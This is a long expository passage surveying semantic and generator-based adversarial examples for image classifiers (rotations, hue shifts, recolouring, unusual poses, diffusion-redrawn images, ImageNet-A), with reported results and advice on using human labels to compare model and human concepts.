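People ignore many changes that they can plainly see. A cat in a green-tinted photograph is still a cat, and so is a cat that someone photographed with the camera tilted. To test a model with such changes, a tester chooses a transformation that people regard as irrelevant to the category, gives it a few adjustable numbers, and searches for a setting that changes the model's answer. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, define what this search should find. Starting from a picture x, a semantic adversarial example is any picture x\* for which

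h(x\*) = h(x) and f(x\*) ≠ f(x)

The definition does not limit the distance between the two pictures. Its first half requires a human label, but most testers assume that people would give the same label at every setting of the transformation, just as testers using small perturbations assume it for every picture within the ball.

### A shift that no useful ball contains

Take a row of alternating black and white pixels:

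0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1

Now move it one pixel to the right and let the pattern continue at the left edge:

1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0

A person sees the same stripes, but every value has changed by 1, the full range from black to white. The L-infinity distance is therefore 1, and no row of this length is farther from the original in L-infinity, L1 or L2. An L-infinity ball around the original must have a radius of at least 1 to contain the shifted row, so it also contains every other possible picture.

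Photographs are smoother than stripes, so a one-pixel shift changes most pixel values only slightly. But a single dark edge against a bright background is enough to bring the L-infinity distance close to 1.

### Rotation and translation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated each picture by an angle θ and then shifted it by a pixels horizontally and b pixels vertically. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

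u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b

They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of about 10% of the picture's width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Combining 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts gives 775 settings, few enough to try them all. The table gives percentages of correct answers. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the network gets it right at every setting.

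| Dataset and training | Unaltered | One random setting | All 775 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, L-infinity adversarial | 98.7 | 88.0 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, random rotations and shifts | 99.5 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity adversarial | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
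| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |

As with random noise, errors can be rare even when most pictures have at least one altered version that the model gets wrong. The ordinary MNIST network classifies 94% of randomly moved digits correctly, but about three in four digits can be moved in at least one way that causes an error. Anyone comparing concepts should report both figures.

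L-infinity training helped little or not at all. On MNIST it made the network much worse, mostly because of shifts. Under shifts alone, the score fell from 89.8% to 34.1%, while under rotations alone it stayed near 71%. On CIFAR-10 it raised the worst-case score from 2.8% to 6.0% but lowered the score on unaltered pictures by 12 points. Engstrom and colleagues did not test any adversarially trained network on ImageNet.

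Gradient attacks work well inside an Lp ball but are poor at finding rotations and shifts that fool a model. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a gradient search left accuracy at 62.7%, while trying ten random settings brought it down to 20.1%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a gradient search stops at a nearby one.

These networks are old, and newer ones handle shifts well but rotation less well. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2, a successor to DINO, by using its features to outline the objects in photographs. The average overlap with the correct outlines was 0.762 on unaltered pictures and 0.760 after a shift, but 0.476 when the pictures were upside down and 0.456 after a quarter turn. These figures are averages, not the results of a search for the worst case, and the rotations are far larger than 30°.

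### Hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran describe each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue levels). In their test, they shift every pixel's hue by the same amount and every pixel's saturation by a second amount, and leave the value unchanged. They try up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts, starting with no change in saturation and gradually allowing larger changes, because very vivid or nearly grey pictures look less natural.

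Shifting the colours of CIFAR-10 pictures lowered the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of pictures, the first random hue was enough to make the network misclassify them. Training against L-infinity perturbations gave almost no protection, as the accuracy of a network trained this way fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. A network trained on colour-shifted pictures kept an accuracy of 69.1%.

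Hosseini and Poovendran justify the test with psychological research showing that people name new objects by shape more than by other properties. They judged for themselves that the objects stayed recognisable. *SCOOTER* (2025) later collected people's ratings of pictures made with this attack.

Recent classifiers still depend on colour. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet and found that its accuracy dropped sharply at some hues. Turning the test images grey lowered it from 73.9% to 62.4%. They trained a second network partly to imitate a model that had learned from event-camera data. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so they capture mainly edges. The second network's accuracy was steady at all hues and fell only from 69.7% to 64.6% on grey images.

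Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also make mistakes on grey ones. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested several of them on grey pictures of 708 kinds of object. The models often failed to name the object, and did even worse when asked its colour in the picture, which was always grey. They may have answered with the object's usual colour instead.

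### Recolouring and texture

A uniform hue shift changes every colour in an image, so the sky and grass look strange. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a network that colours black-and-white photographs. The network takes each pixel's brightness and a set of colour hints, and fills in the remaining colour. The attack adjusts the hints until a classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. To keep the result natural, the attack takes its initial hints from regions where the network predicts the colour with high confidence, such as a grey road, and leaves the network free to recolour things like umbrellas.

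Their texture attack measures how often pairs of visual features occur together anywhere in a picture. These statistics capture surface patterns but not the layout of objects. The attack changes the pixels until the statistics resemble those of a photograph from the wrong category. It also favours changes that directly raise the classifier's score for that category, so a success does not prove that texture alone caused the mistake.

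Both attacks nearly always succeeded on ResNet-50. Bhattad and colleagues then tested the resulting pictures on two versions of a larger network, ResNet-152. In a typical setting, recoloured pictures fooled the ordinary version 14.1% of the time and the adversarially trained version 12.5% of the time. For texture, the figures were 10.9% and 2.1%. Adversarial training therefore seems to help against texture changes but hardly at all against colour changes. The comparison is weak, though, because nobody ran the attacks directly on the adversarially trained network.

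In the user study, 598 people saw pairs of pictures, one original and one altered, for three seconds and picked the one that looked real. They chose the recoloured picture 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%, where 50% would mean they could not tell altered from original. The altered pictures therefore looked fairly realistic, but participants were not asked what the pictures showed.

Other researchers test texture with pictures that combine the shape of one category with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people classify these pictures by shape about 95% of the time, while ResNet-50 classifies them by texture on 70–80% of trials. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), a network whose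 training imitated the development of human sight classified by shape more often than every other model tested, including vision-language models.

The size of this difference is uncertain. *Visual Anagrams* also reports that removing the texture from the background, but not the object, makes ordinary networks look much more shape-based. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that people often disagree about which texture the standard pictures contain. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for a set with clearer textures. If people can't identify a texture, a model can hardly be wrong to ignore it or choose a different one.

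### Unusual poses

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used detailed 3D models of 30 objects found around roads, such as school buses and traffic lights. Three angles and three coordinates set each object's pose. Inception-v3, a leading classifier a few years earlier, recognised 83.2% of ordinary views but only 3.09% of random poses for the median object.

Alcorn and colleagues also found that turning an object by 8° to 10° could change the network's answer. But they started from random poses that the network happened to classify correctly. Many of these were probably near the limit of what it could recognise, so the result is weak evidence about a clear front view. Some random poses also placed the object far from the camera, where it would be small. They did not ask people to label the pictures, and they call the task of classifying an arbitrary pose ill-posed.

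They did not test a network trained against Lp perturbations either. They did train one on the poses themselves, which cut its error rate on the 30 objects from 99.7% to 6.7%. Its error rate on new objects from the same categories was still 89.2%, so learning how particular buses look from below did not teach it to recognize other buses from that angle.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) collected the missing human data in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects upright and in unusual poses, and had people and models choose between two labels for each picture, so random guessing would score 50%.

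| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The researchers chose nearly half of the unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, which biases the comparison against networks. On the poses that EfficientNet got right, people were still nearly perfect and the best of the five vision networks scored 82%. Gemini's result shows that not all models have this weakness. All three chatbots date from 2024, so newer versions may do better.

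Models still did worse than people on harder versions of the task. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models on matching two-dimensional shapes after several simultaneous changes, such as a new orientation, surface and background. Every model scored below 80%, while people were almost always right.

### What a failure describes

An Lp attack returns thousands of tiny pixel changes that nobody can interpret, so it shows that two concepts differ but not how. A pose attack is easier to interpret because it returns only six numbers, which give the object's position and rotation. If a network's errors increase steadily as a bus tips over, it's reasonable to describe its concept as "bus standing on its wheels", where the human concept is simply "bus". The tester can then describe part of the disagreement set D in words, as buses that have tipped over.

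A failure at one setting doesn't show what a network's concept requires. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles at which ImageNet networks failed on 50 pictures and found them scattered, with correct answers in between. A network that recognises a dog at 10° and 20° but not at 15° doesn't simply require dogs to be upright. An error rate that rises with the angle, averaged over many pictures, is better evidence of such a requirement.

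It also helps to run the test in reverse and add the suspected property to a picture of something else. When Bhattad and colleagues let their colouring network use any colours, it tinted pictures green to make a classifier label them "golf cart", as one would expect if the classifier associates golf carts with grass. To get a car labelled as a tench, a kind of fish, it turned the grey road blue. They guessed that the classifier took the blue for sea. Nobody tested this guess, and tench live in fresh water, but the blue road still narrows the search for a cause more than pixel noise could.

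Transformations can have side effects that mislead the tester. Rotating a picture cuts off its corners and leaves black wedges at the edges. Engstrom and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 pictures on a larger black canvas so that nothing was lost, and the worst-case accuracy of an ordinarily trained network was still only 6.6%. But borders matter too, because networks trained with one kind of border did much worse with another. Shifting hue can also change brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same "value", but on an ordinary screen the yellow is about 13 times as bright, so a hue shift can weaken an object's outline as well as change its colour. Testers can control for a side effect by using a picture that has it but not the change being tested, such as an upright picture with black wedges.

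Even a clear failure does not show which part of a model is responsible. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.7% on a task with rotated handwritten characters. A simple classifier using the model's visual features identified the angle of rotation 83.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The rest of the model therefore failed to use information that the visual features contained.

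### Who decides what is irrelevant?

All of these tests depend on the tester's choice of transformation. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes an earlier attack, ColorFool, whose designers listed by hand the things they thought had colours people care about: sky, water, plants and human beings. Bhattad and colleagues used their colouring network to make a similar choice. Either choice may be sensible, but if it is wrong, the model will appear to be at fault.

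To check that a change keeps the category, a tester can ask people to name pictures from across the whole range of settings, with "none" as an option, and narrow the range until their labels hold. The tester should then collect labels for some of the pictures that the search returned, because a search tends to pick out extreme cases. *ColorBench* (2025) does part of this check. It shifts the hue of regions irrelevant to the question a model has to answer, and human experts remove edits that look unnatural. *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres* (Naderi, Goli and Kasaei, 2021) warped pictures of digits with a three-number mixture of rotation, shift, shear and scaling. Its human evaluation gave a success rate of 93.5%, so the assumption that such changes keep the category was not fully reliable even for digits.

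Colour needs particular care because it helps define some categories. A lemon's yellow has a hue of about 60°, and a shift of 30° turns it into the green of a lime. A red traffic light with its hues rotated may still be a traffic light, but it is no longer red. Hosseini and Poovendran's search allows any hue, which is defensible for CIFAR-10 classes such as trucks and frogs but not for fruit.

Training a model to ignore colour can do harm for the same reason. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studied models that control robots from camera pictures. On one set of simulated tasks, an untreated model succeeded 89.4% of the time in colour and 10.0% in grey. A model trained under varied lighting scored 89.8% in colour and 90.5% in grey. The second model passes by the standard of this section, but it had learned to ignore colour, which is a fault when objects differ only in colour. Tramèr and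 colleagues found the same kind of invariance error in robust MNIST networks. To catch it, a test needs both pairs of pictures in which the colour should change the answer and pairs in which it should not, scored separately.

People also struggle to recognise objects in some poses. When Ollikka and colleagues showed images for only 40 milliseconds, people often failed if the object's long axis pointed towards them or if a distinctive part, such as the face of a watch, was hidden. With unlimited time they recovered almost completely, though choosing between two labels made this easier. A tester should therefore let people look for as long as they like and name the object without prompts, and should count only the poses they recognise. Brief exposures are fairer for testing whether a network resembles human vision at a glance. Even with brief exposures, networks and people made different mistakes.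 Networks called a stretcher a matchstick, apparently because of its legs, while people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade.

Passing a test shows robustness only to the transformations in that test. Lp training gave little or no protection against rotation and colour changes, and it can lower accuracy on other kinds of change. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP models on photographs of objects that carried a sticker with the wrong word on it. Adversarially trained versions scored 31.6%, lower than ordinary CLIP. To check whether robustness extends further, a tester can keep some transformations and some objects out of the training data and test on those. It also helps to combine changes. Engstrom and colleagues found that when they added pixel perturbations to rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, so a model can do tolerably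 well on each test alone and still fail when both changes occur together.

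## Images generated from scratch or redrawn by a generative model

A tester who rotates or recolours photographs has to choose in advance which property to vary. The tester doesn't have to make that choice with a generative model, which learns to produce new pictures like those in its training set. The model can change pose, lighting, background and shape together, or draw a picture from scratch. The tester then searches for a generated picture that the classifier gets wrong. But a picture drawn from scratch has no original whose label it can keep, so someone has to decide what it shows.

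### What counts as "unrestricted"?

Researchers call the pictures that such a search returns unrestricted adversarial examples, though they disagree about what qualifies. Song and colleagues count any realistic picture x with h(x) ≠ f(x), which includes the usual small-perturbation examples. People must be able to assign the picture to a category, so television static that a classifier labels as a cat does not count.

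In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest built on the same idea. Defenders would submit classifiers that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get the code and weights, and could submit any picture they liked. A single picture would break a defence if every human judge called it an obvious bird and the classifier answered "bicycle", or the reverse. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. A classifier could survive by always abstaining, so it would also have to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs.

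A winning classifier would probably never confuse a clear bird with a clear bicycle, but its concept of a bird could still be very different from ours. It could abstain on every penguin. It could also call every toaster a bird, because attackers had to submit images of either a bird or a bicycle.

The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that perturbed pixels and one that rotated and shifted the picture. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project page, lists the scores, for which each model could abstain on a fifth of the pictures. A standard network trained on ImageNet scored 92.2% on the rotated and shifted pictures but 1.6% and 4.0% on the two perturbed sets. In December 2019, a network from Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on all three sets. The organisers wrote in April 2020 that they were checking this result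 and preparing to launch the full contest. In July 2024 that was still the latest news on the page, and the code had not changed since September 2020. The perfect score is weak evidence of robustness to unrestricted attacks, because Brown and colleagues had expected many defences to beat the fixed attacks and fail against new ones.

Later papers again require the generated image to be related to an original. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires it to be "naturally similar" to a given photograph. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) aims for an image that keeps its meaning and "remain[s] undetectable to humans".

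Requiring adversarial images to look real or unedited makes sense when an attacker wants to get a picture past a moderator, but it hinders the comparison of concepts. People call a cat a cat even in an obviously edited photograph or a watercolour. If a model calls either one a truck, its concept differs from theirs, whether or not anyone notices the editing. Song and colleagues' annotators could tell a generated digit from a real one about 77% of the time, so the later definitions that include this requirement would exclude many of those digits, although people could read most of them.

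Song and colleagues' definition suits a test of concepts best, with two changes. It should count only pictures whose label people clearly agree on, as Brown and colleagues do, because a picture that divides five people three to two is poor evidence against a model. It should also include pictures that people label "none", because a model that classifies toasters as birds has a different concept of a bird than people do.

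### Searching a generator for mistakes

Song and colleagues' generator is a function g that takes a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, and a category y, and returns a picture g(z, y). They trained it together with two other networks. One learned to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learned to produce pictures that this network would classify as real. The other, an auxiliary classifier c, learned to predict each picture's category, and the generator learned to produce pictures that c would classify as y.

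To attack a classifier f, they choose an intended category s, say 3, and a wrong answer t, say 8. They draw a random code z⁰ and then adjust z to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log f(t | g(z, s)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(s | g(z, s))

Here m is the length of the code, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms.

- The term with f is small when the classifier under attack gives the wrong answer "8" a high probability.
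- The term with z⁰ is zero while every entry of the code stays within ε of its random start, and grows once any entry moves farther. Without it, the search might return the same picture of a 3 every time.
- The term with c is small when the auxiliary classifier still sees a 3. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11 to the loss (with λ₂ = 1), but at 0.01 it adds 4.6.

The search uses the auxiliary classifier c in place of a human judge. This works only if c and the target classifier f make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues hypothesize. Both networks learn from the same digits, so a picture that fools one may well fool the other.

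Song and colleagues therefore also asked five online workers to label each picture. Workers could choose "N/A" if a picture looked wrong or fitted no category, and the majority vote became the human label. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of these human labels matched the dataset's labels. The researchers used only digits and faces, partly because people find them easier to label than pictures like those in CIFAR-10.

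| Classifier under attack | Success of small perturbations | Success of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first certified network | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| MNIST, second certified network | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers, adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces (male or female), adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The certificates, which cover an L-infinity radius of 0.1, remain correct. They say nothing about a digit that lies far from every test picture.

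In the tests on certified networks, the 86.6% and 88.8% in the last column are the shares of generated pictures that people read as the intended digit. The search kept only pictures that fooled the network, so these figures do not measure how often the network errs on generated digits. The generator failed on the other 13.4% and 11.2%. For pictures intended as a 1, people confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3%.

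Song and colleagues also tested other networks on the confirmed pictures. All of these digits had fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network, but an ordinarily trained network of the same design classified 95.1% of them correctly, and an ordinary ResNet classified 92.7% correctly. The two certified networks did worse, at 77.1% and 84.3%. Most of the errors were therefore specific to the attacked network, so they look more like isolated mistakes than like a different concept of a digit. When the search could also add pixel noise of up to 0.3, the errors transferred more often, and the second certified network's accuracy fell to 63.0%.

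### Redrawing photographs with diffusion models

Diffusion models made it possible to do the same with realistic photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, usually guided by a label or a text prompt. Many of these models work on a compressed representation of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

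A tester can also run the steps backwards, turning a photograph of a cat into a noisy code from which the model would rebuild almost the same photograph. The tester then searches nearby codes for one that produces a picture the classifier mislabels.

Neighbouring codes can produce very different pictures, a problem that Jiang and colleagues call "semantic drift". They also warn that a search that tries to fool the classifier and preserve the picture at the same time can end up fooling the classifier by degrading the picture. Their method instead first trains a small set of extra weights until the model reproduces the photograph even from a disturbed code, and only then looks for a code that fools a classifier.

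Another approach treats the attack as sampling. Zhang and colleagues explain it as a product of two densities, which Andi Zhang had introduced with other co-authors in 2024:

p(x) ∝ p_fool(x) · p_keep(x)

The density p_fool is proportional to exp(−c · loss), where the loss is small when the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. The density p_keep is proportional to exp(−distance from the original photograph). Up to a constant, the log of their product is −c · loss − distance, so the most probable picture is the one an ordinary search with a distance penalty would find. With squared L2 distance, p_keep is a Gaussian centered on the photograph. But p_keep can be any distribution, including a diffusion model trained on the photograph. In that case, a picture counts as close if the model is likely to generate it.

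Suppose that, when asked for a cat, a generator draws an ordinary cat 80% of the time, a cat in an odd pose 19% of the time and, by mistake, a dog 1% of the time.

| Picture | Generator's share | Weight for fooling the classifier | Product | Share of the attack's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.0080 | 10.7% |
| Cat in an odd pose | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.0570 | 76.5% |
| Dog | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 12.8% |

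The attack mostly returns odd poses, which is what it is meant to find. But faulty images, which make up only 1% of what the generator normally produces, make up 13% of the attack's output, and the classifier is right not to label them "cat".

### From one photograph to a concept

With a single photograph, the two densities overlap very little, because few pictures both look like a particular photograph of a corgi and are classified as a goldfish. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the photograph with a set of pictures of the same thing, such as that corgi in many poses and places. They took 26 animals and objects, each with a handful of photographs, and used an image generator to make 30 more pictures of each. They then trained a diffusion model on each set and used it as p_keep.

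Each animal or object was paired with 30 wrong ImageNet labels as targets, for a total of 780 attacks, and the best of ten samples was kept from each attack. ResNet-50 gave the target label to 97.8% of the resulting images. When the diffusion model was trained on only one photograph, the rate was 59.2%.

Five annotators judged whether each picture showed the "same item" as the original. The score was 96.5%, compared with 80.4% for the single-photograph version. These figures come from choosing the sample that only just fooled the network. Choosing the sample with the highest probability for the wrong label fooled ResNet-50 equally often, but the score fell to 88.1%. People seem more likely to see something else in a picture when the classifier gives the wrong label a higher probability.

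Asking annotators whether an image shows the "same item" doesn't test whether its category has changed. The instructions told them to answer no if a change of colour affected how well they recognised the item, even though a blue trainer repainted red is still a trainer. One of the 26 items, a toy monster, fits no obvious ImageNet category, so the network would have been wrong whatever label it returned. To compare concepts, one would have to ask people which of the classifier's labels, if any, fits the picture.

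### Examples from a description

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, start from a sentence, such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe", and try to generate a picture that matches it but that the classifier labels as something else. A classifier that mistakes a great white shark for a tiger shark has still identified it as a shark, so their stricter test excludes such errors. For the canoe, it counts a wrong label only if WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns from general to specific, does not list that label as a kind of boat.

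Hu and colleagues check meaning by having the generator produce an ordinary picture, which they call an exemplar, along with each adversarial one. The exemplar should look nearly the same as its partner, and the classifier should label it correctly. If 90 of 100 exemplars receive the right label, and 63 of those 90 have a partner that fools the classifier, the relative success rate is 63/90, or 70%. Hu and colleagues made their attacks with one network at a time and averaged the results over six. The rate was 62–76% for specific ImageNet labels and 48–57% for the broader categories, depending on the network.

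Using the exemplar removes cases where the generator failed outright, but it has two drawbacks for comparing concepts. First, it discards any pair whose exemplar the classifier misreads, even if people would find that exemplar clear, and the test should count such mistakes. Second, the adversarial picture gets its label from a neighbour at a small LPIPS distance. This is a perceptual ball around a generated picture, and it has the same risk as other perceptual balls that LPIPS may give a small distance to a change people can see.

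### Attacks that see only the classifier's scores

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, published a method that needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It adds a little noise to the code of a photograph and removes it again in five steps. At each step it tries small random changes u₁ to u_q to the code z and estimates the direction that helps the attack most:

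ĝ = (1/q) Σ [ S(z + ηuₖ) − S(z) ] / η · uₖ

S is the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to its most likely wrong answer, and η is the size of the trial change. The attack then moves each entry of the code up or down according to the sign of ĝ, much as PGD does with pixels.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven classifiers. With 720 queries per image, the attack cut average accuracy from 89.4% to 12.1%. The strongest earlier method in the comparison, by Jiang and colleagues, reduced it to 17.7%, but generated its images using other networks, without querying the one under attack. On four adversarially trained networks, the newer attack cut accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6%.

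Chen and colleagues checked whether the pictures kept their meaning by looking at examples and by using LPIPS, similar measures, and FID, which compares the statistics of a whole collection of pictures with those of a reference collection. They report no human labels. The lack of labels matters most for the strongest version of the attack, which steers the denoising towards the classifier's second choice and, they warn, may therefore add features of the wrong category. This version cut average accuracy across the eleven classifiers to 6.1%, while the average LPIPS distance from the original pictures rose from 0.107 to 0.164. Some of the extra errors may be pictures that now show the category the classifier chose.

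### When the generator makes the mistake

If nobody labels the generated pictures, the tester uses the requested category in place of a human label. Any picture the generator gets wrong can then count as a mistake by the classifier.

Suppose a tester generates 100 pictures meant to show cats. People would say 10 of them are not cats, and the classifier rejects 15. The apparent error rate is 15%, but the true rate depends on how many of the 10 non-cats the classifier rejected.

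| Non-cats among the 15 rejected | Cats wrongly rejected | Non-cats wrongly accepted | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

Wrongly rejected cats could make up 5% to 15% of all pictures. A comparison of concepts should also count the non-cats that the classifier accepts, which widens the range to 5% to 25%. If the generator's error rate is at least as high as the classifier's rejection rate, the experiment cannot show that the classifier wrongly rejected any cats.

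Something similar happened when Hu and colleagues extended their method to three-dimensional objects. Their attack reached a relative success rate of 92.2% against ResNet-50, but the network recognised only 21.5% of the objects before any attack. That low accuracy could mean either that most of the objects did not look like their descriptions or that the network performs poorly on computer-generated objects. Hu and colleagues see the same difficulty in attacks that search through every denoising step at once, where it is hard to tell whether the attack has fooled the classifier or the generator.

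A search makes the problem worse than the table suggests, because it looks for pictures that the classifier doesn't label as cats, and those where the generator failed to draw a cat are easy to find. The invented generator above drew dogs 1% of the time, but they made up 13% of the attack's output. The low figures for Song and colleagues' 1s may have a similar cause. A 1 has so few strokes that the easiest way to make a network misread it may be to turn it into something else. One could test this guess by asking people to label 1s that the generator drew without an attack.

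Transfer is also harder to interpret than it was for small perturbations, where an error shared by several networks suggested that they relied on the same faint patterns. Zhang and colleagues point out that the generated pictures that transfer best often contain clear features of the wrong category, and that some methods accept pictures with a whole object of that category added. If a picture shows a cat beside a goldfish, several networks may label it "goldfish" because it does contain a goldfish.

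The remedy is to collect human labels at two stages:

1. Generate pictures without any search, and have people label a random sample of them, with "none" as an option. The sample should include pictures that the classifier accepted. In the example, labels might reveal that 8 of the 10 non-cats were among the 15 rejected pictures. The classifier would then have rejected 7 of 90 real cats and accepted 2 non-cats.
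2. Run the search, and have people label the pictures it returns. Count a disagreement only if people agree on a label that differs from the classifier's.

A tester can estimate the error rate from images generated without a search, and use a search to find out whether rarer errors exist and what they look like. The tester can also drop the intended label and generate images on which two classifiers disagree, since at least one classifier's label must then differ from the human one.

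### Pictures that the generator never draws

Human labels can correct a generator's mistakes but cannot add the pictures it fails to produce. Song and colleagues note that an ideal generator would produce exactly the pictures that people accept as members of the category. Searching all its codes would then reveal every unrestricted adversarial example. Real generators cover much less. For example, one trained on MNIST draws white digits on a black background, so it is unlikely ever to produce a 7 made of matchsticks.

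Diffusion models cover a much wider range of images, but their outputs also show recurring patterns. Hu and colleagues found that backgrounds were too uniform when the text prompt controlled the whole image. Weakening the prompt's influence near the edges made the backgrounds more varied. With a tight limit on how far the adversarial image could move from its exemplar, this change raised the relative success rate from 48.3% to 52.3%.

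A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that two concepts agree. The evidence is even weaker if the generator and the classifier were trained on the same photographs, because they probably have the same gaps. If those photographs include no hairless cats, the classifier may well misclassify one, but the generator is unlikely to generate one.

The success rate also depends on the range of pictures the generator can produce. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with a single sample per attempt, the attack succeeded 26.0% of the time when the diffusion model had learned one picture and 81.4% when it had learned thirty. The network and its concepts were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the pictures the attack could reach. Comparisons of two classifiers should therefore use the same generator and number of attempts for both, and should report the concept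 divergence as specific to that generator's pictures.

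## Unmodified photographs that models misread

Photo-sharing websites may include images that a given generator never produces, such as one of a hairless cat. A tester can therefore search real photographs for ones that a model misclassifies but people recognize. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) collected 7,500 such photographs in a dataset called ImageNet-A.

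Some researchers also count computer-generated images as "natural". Jia and colleagues tested 22 models on "natural adversarial scenarios", which include ImageNet-A and generated pictures of animals. They searched for prompts whose pictures misled a classifier, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". To keep the right animal in the picture, they used a similarity score from CLIP, which was also one of the models they tested. CLIP then classified only 38.25% of these pictures correctly. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many of the errors occurred because the generator failed to draw the intended animal.

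### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues built the dataset in five steps:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's thousand categories so that any confusion between them would be glaring. Taking a Persian cat for a candle is a worse error than mixing up two breeds of terrier. They also left out categories that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb".
2. They downloaded photographs that users had tagged with these categories, mainly from the wildlife site iNaturalist and from Flickr.
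3. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. If either version got any crop right, or gave the correct category a probability above 15%, they discarded the photograph.
4. They kept at most 15 photographs of each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, so that no single error dominated.
5. Graduate students who had memorised the categories went through the rest by hand, and kept clear pictures that showed only one of them.

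For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students picked 80.

A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's thousand categories, so a person would label them "none". For example, ImageNet has a category for triceratops but not for Tyrannosaurus, which appears in ImageNet-O. The set includes only photographs that ResNet-50 assigned to some ImageNet category with high confidence.

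### From 2% to 92%

Ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on ImageNet's own photographs of the 200 categories. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students scored about 90% on ImageNet-A, where the models of the time did far worse. The last two rows of the table come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which tests networks that match pictures to category names without training on ImageNet's labels.

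| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained again from scratch | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million photographs | 11.4% |
| DeiT-base, a network without convolutions | 28.2% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 92.6% |

Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion captioned web pictures. Adding 22 million captioned videos raised its score from 91.2% to 92.6%. Captions do not seem essential, though. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a simple classifier using features from DINOv3, which learns from pictures alone, scored just below Perception Encoder and above SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-A.

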